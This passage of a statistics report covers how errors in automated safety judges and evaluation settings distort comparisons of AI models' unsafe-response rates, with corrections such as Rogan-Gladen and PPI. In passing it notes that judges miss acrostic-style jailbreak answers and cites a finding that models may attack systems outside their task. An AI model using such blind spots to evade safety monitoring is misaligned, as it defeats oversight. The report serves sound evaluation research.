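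Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 labels 10% of a model's answers unsafe. Correcting for the judge's errors gives a rate of 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 59 are truly unsafe, and the judge labels 53 of them correctly. It also labels 47 of the 941 safe answers unsafe, so nearly half of its unsafe labels are wrong.

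If the same judge had flagged only 2% of the answers, the formula would give −3.5%. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of safe answers should flag about 5% of even a perfectly safe model's answers. Unless the sample is small, a clearly negative estimate means the specificity figure doesn't fit this model's answers.

### A judge that is harsher on one model

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by J, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a J of 0.85, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.5. The smaller gap makes the test miss more real differences, but two equally safe models still get equal expected rates, so the test doesn't produce extra false positives.

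Unequal errors are more harmful. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 10%, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both. Its specificity is 0.98 for model A and 0.94 for model B, perhaps because B adds long warnings that mention the danger. The reported rates are then

- model A: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 10.8%
- model B: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.06 = 14.4%.

More questions make this worse, because they narrow the interval around a gap of 3.6 points when the true gap is zero (own arithmetic).

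| Separate questions per model | p-value for a gap of 3.6 points | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.28 | 19% |
| 500 | 0.09 | 40% |
| 2,000 | 0.0006 | 93% |

Pairing the questions or adjusting for clusters doesn't help, because neither changes the labels. When failures are rare, specificity matters most. The four-point difference in specificity applies to the 90% of answers that are safe, so it adds 3.6 points to the gap. The same difference in sensitivity would add only 0.4 points, because it would apply to the 10% that are unsafe.

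A judge can be this much better at marking one model's answers than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judge models mark answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. On maths questions, its J was 0.40 for Gemma's and 0.52 for Qwen's, a difference that could be chance. These judges were marking correctness, and the gap between models may be smaller or larger when judges mark safety.

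A Rogan-Gladen correction requires measuring the judge's accuracy separately on each model. If an evaluator measures it only on model A and applies the result to both, the correction adjusts A's rate to the correct 10%, but B's to 0.124/0.88, or 14.1%. The false gap grows from 3.6 points to 4.1 (own arithmetic). In Fiedler's biology case, using one set of accuracy figures for both models produced a confident estimate that the wrong model was better.

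### Uncertainty about the judge

Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a limited number of hand-labelled answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, includes this uncertainty in its intervals. GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of review comments were similar, and on a hand-labelled set it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study then used a cluster bootstrap that resampled whole papers 10,000 times. For each resample, it drew a new sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions based on those counts and applied the Rogan-Gladen formula.

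For a safety judge with the same record, a reported unsafe-response rate of 10% would be corrected to 8.1%. However many questions the model answered, uncertainty about the judge's accuracy would by itself produce a 95% interval of about 4% to 12%. Nearly all of that width comes from having only 94 cases to estimate specificity (own arithmetic). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a way to allocate the hand-labelling that narrows the interval.

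*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* applied the correction to its hallucination rates, which included false medical claims, invented citations and unsafe advice. An automated detector labelled the answers of 15 models. On a test set of 260 cases, the detector had a sensitivity of 83.2% and a specificity of about 81% (the specificity is my calculation). The researchers used 10,000 simulated draws to include the detector's uncertainty in their 95% intervals.

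With that detector, J is about 0.64, so the correction multiplies every gap between models by nearly 1.6. Reported rates of 60% and 80% would become about 64% and 95% (own arithmetic). But the test set gives only one sensitivity and one specificity for all 15 models, and its flawed cases came from prompts on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had hallucinated. If the detector flags some models' responses more readily than others', the correction doesn't remove that bias. The study describes the correction only for the rates and their intervals, while its chi-square test compares counts of labels.

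### How accurate are safety judges?

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven automated safety judges on a Chinese benchmark. They wrote 538 risky questions and turned them into 8,877 adversarial ones with 21 techniques, such as role-play, translation and encoding. Four models answered every question. The least sensitive judge flagged 23% of the unsafe answers to the adversarial questions, and the most sensitive flagged 64%.

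The table shows what three of the judges would report for two of the models if each judge's errors were the same for every model. The last two columns are this report's own calculations, except for the reference rates.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Rate for Kimi-K2.5 | Rate for Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | – | – | 30.1% | 11.7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 87.6% | 27.8% | 18.4% |
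| WildGuard | 23.1% | 96.9% | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 31.1% | 61.3% | 65.9% |

PolyGuard flagged 69% of safe answers but only 43% of unsafe ones, so its J is negative and it would give the safer model the higher unsafe-response rate. With thousands of questions per model, this reversed difference would be highly significant.

A judge's error rate probably differs between models because it depends on the type of attack. Some prompts asked for an acrostic, a text in which the first characters of the lines spell out a harmful phrase. All seven judges missed at least 86% of the unsafe answers to these prompts. Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 resisted most role-play attacks but often failed on acrostics, so judges probably miss a larger share of their failures than of Kimi's. An automated judge could therefore make these two models look safer relative to Kimi than they are, even if it always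 gives identical answers the same score.

Comparisons between harm categories have the same problem. On the adversarial questions, the judges' disagreement with the reference labels varied by category as well as by attack, so one category can look worse than another because the judge scores its responses less accurately.

How unclear verdicts are counted also matters. One judge, Qwen3Guard, can label an answer "disputed". Counting those answers as unsafe instead of safe raised its sensitivity from 45% to 60%, but also raised its false alarms from 7% to 15% of safe answers.

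The reference labels can also be wrong. Three language models labelled each answer, a fourth reviewed the disagreements, and human experts checked samples, including 20% of the unanimous cases. This process could miss errors that the models share. The extreme results, such as the missed acrostics, are therefore more reliable than small differences between judges.

### Settings that reverse the order

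Even with perfect labels, the result depends on how the evaluator ran the models, including whether they used a chatbot's website or its API and how many attempts they made. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" means different things in different studies, some of which count the best of many attempts. A model that gives an unsafe answer 2% of the time has a 64% chance of giving at least one in 50 independent attempts (own arithmetic).

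Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, measured how often ordinary settings change which of two models scores better. They ran Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B on five benchmarks, varying four settings:

- the wording of the instructions (four versions)
- the randomness of the answers (three levels)
- the number of worked examples in the prompt (none, three or five)
- the scoring method, which either reads the model's written answer or compares the probabilities it assigns to fixed options.

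For each pair of models, they calculated the share of configurations that rank the two models in the opposite order from the majority. This share can be at most 50%, when the configurations split evenly. The table shows the least stable pair on each benchmark. The "core" column leaves out the most random setting and the instructions that ask for step-by-step reasoning, since neither is a standard default for these benchmarks.

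| Benchmark | What it measures | Configurations | Reversed, all | Reversed, core | Orders of the three models, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 48 | 47.9% | 40.7% | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 48 | 43.8% | 40.7% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate | 48 | 35.4% | 44.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | Refusal of harmless requests | 48 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 12 | 25.0% | 0% | 3 |

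On XSTest, an evaluator could obtain any ranking of the three models by choosing the settings. On TruthfulQA, part of the instability comes from switching between scoring methods. No pairs reversed when Li and colleagues used only option probabilities, but 36.1% still reversed when they used only written answers.

These shares count every reversal, however small the gap, so two nearly equal models can swap places often even if neither order is statistically significant. The models are also small and compressed to run on consumer hardware, and none of the benchmarks tests whether a model complies with harmful requests.

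Some effects of setup are clearly large enough to matter, though. Li and colleagues ran one of the models, Qwen, through three popular evaluation packages with the same nominal settings, and its TruthfulQA scores differed by up to 21.7 points. A gap that size between two models, each tested on its own 300 questions, would give a p-value below 0.000001 (own arithmetic). The packages differ in exactly what they score, so their results aren't interchangeable even under the same benchmark name.

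Newer models show similar effects when they work as agents, carrying out tasks with tools. The software that gives an agent's model its instructions and executes its actions is called a harness. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), changing the harness changed the same model's attack success rate more than fourfold. GLM-5.2 was the safest model under one harness and MiniMax M3 under two others. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026) found that the choice of harness affected the safety of stronger coding models more than that of weaker ones. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary OpenAI experiments in which replacing the research setup with a production harness and system prompt could reduce a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task more than 100-fold.

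Harnesses, like judges, are a problem when they affect models differently. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which measures ability instead of safety, found no detectable difference between any two of three harnesses when averaged over seven models. For individual models, however, the differences ranged from −14.4 to +8.9 points, so the choice of harness can still change which of two models scores higher.

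### Checking whether a verdict holds

The best check on the judge is to label a random sample of each model's answers by hand. The labellers shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or what the judge decided. The sample has to include answers that the judge called safe, because any unsafe answers it missed will be among them.

Small samples won't show whether the judge treats the models equally. If the judge's specificity is 0.98 for one model and 0.94 for the other, 100 safe answers from each would typically produce 2 and 6 false alarms, and Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.28. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 370 safe answers per model (own arithmetic).

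The hand labels can also correct the rates directly. The simplest version of a method called PPI starts with the hand-labelled rate in the sample, adds the judge's rate on all the answers, and subtracts the judge's rate on the sample. Suppose the judge flags 14.4% of model B's 2,000 answers. In a random sample of 400, it flags 15.0%, while people find 10.5% unsafe. The corrected rate is 10.5 + 14.4 − 15.0 = 9.9%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's labels less weight when they are unreliable. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true difference between models about 95% of the time, even with poor judges.

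The evaluator should then repeat the test with a second judge, preferably from another developer. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps* did this with Claude models. On privacy leaks, the two judges agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.905 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). On hallucinations, kappa with the human reference labels was 0.638 for the GPT-based detector and only 0.369 for the Claude-based one. If two judges give different verdicts, the evaluator can use the hand labels to decide which one to trust. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than hand labels, since all seven of Yang and colleagues' judges missed most of the same acrostics.

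The last check is to rerun both models under a second reasonable configuration, such as different instructions or another harness. The evaluator should choose the second judge and configuration before seeing any results, and publish every result. An evaluator who claims a difference only if it is significant in the same direction in every comparison doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because this requirement makes false positives rarer. If the models' order changes, the evaluator should report the result as specific to a judge and configuration, for example "model A had the lower rate under the default instructions, but not under the alternative ones".
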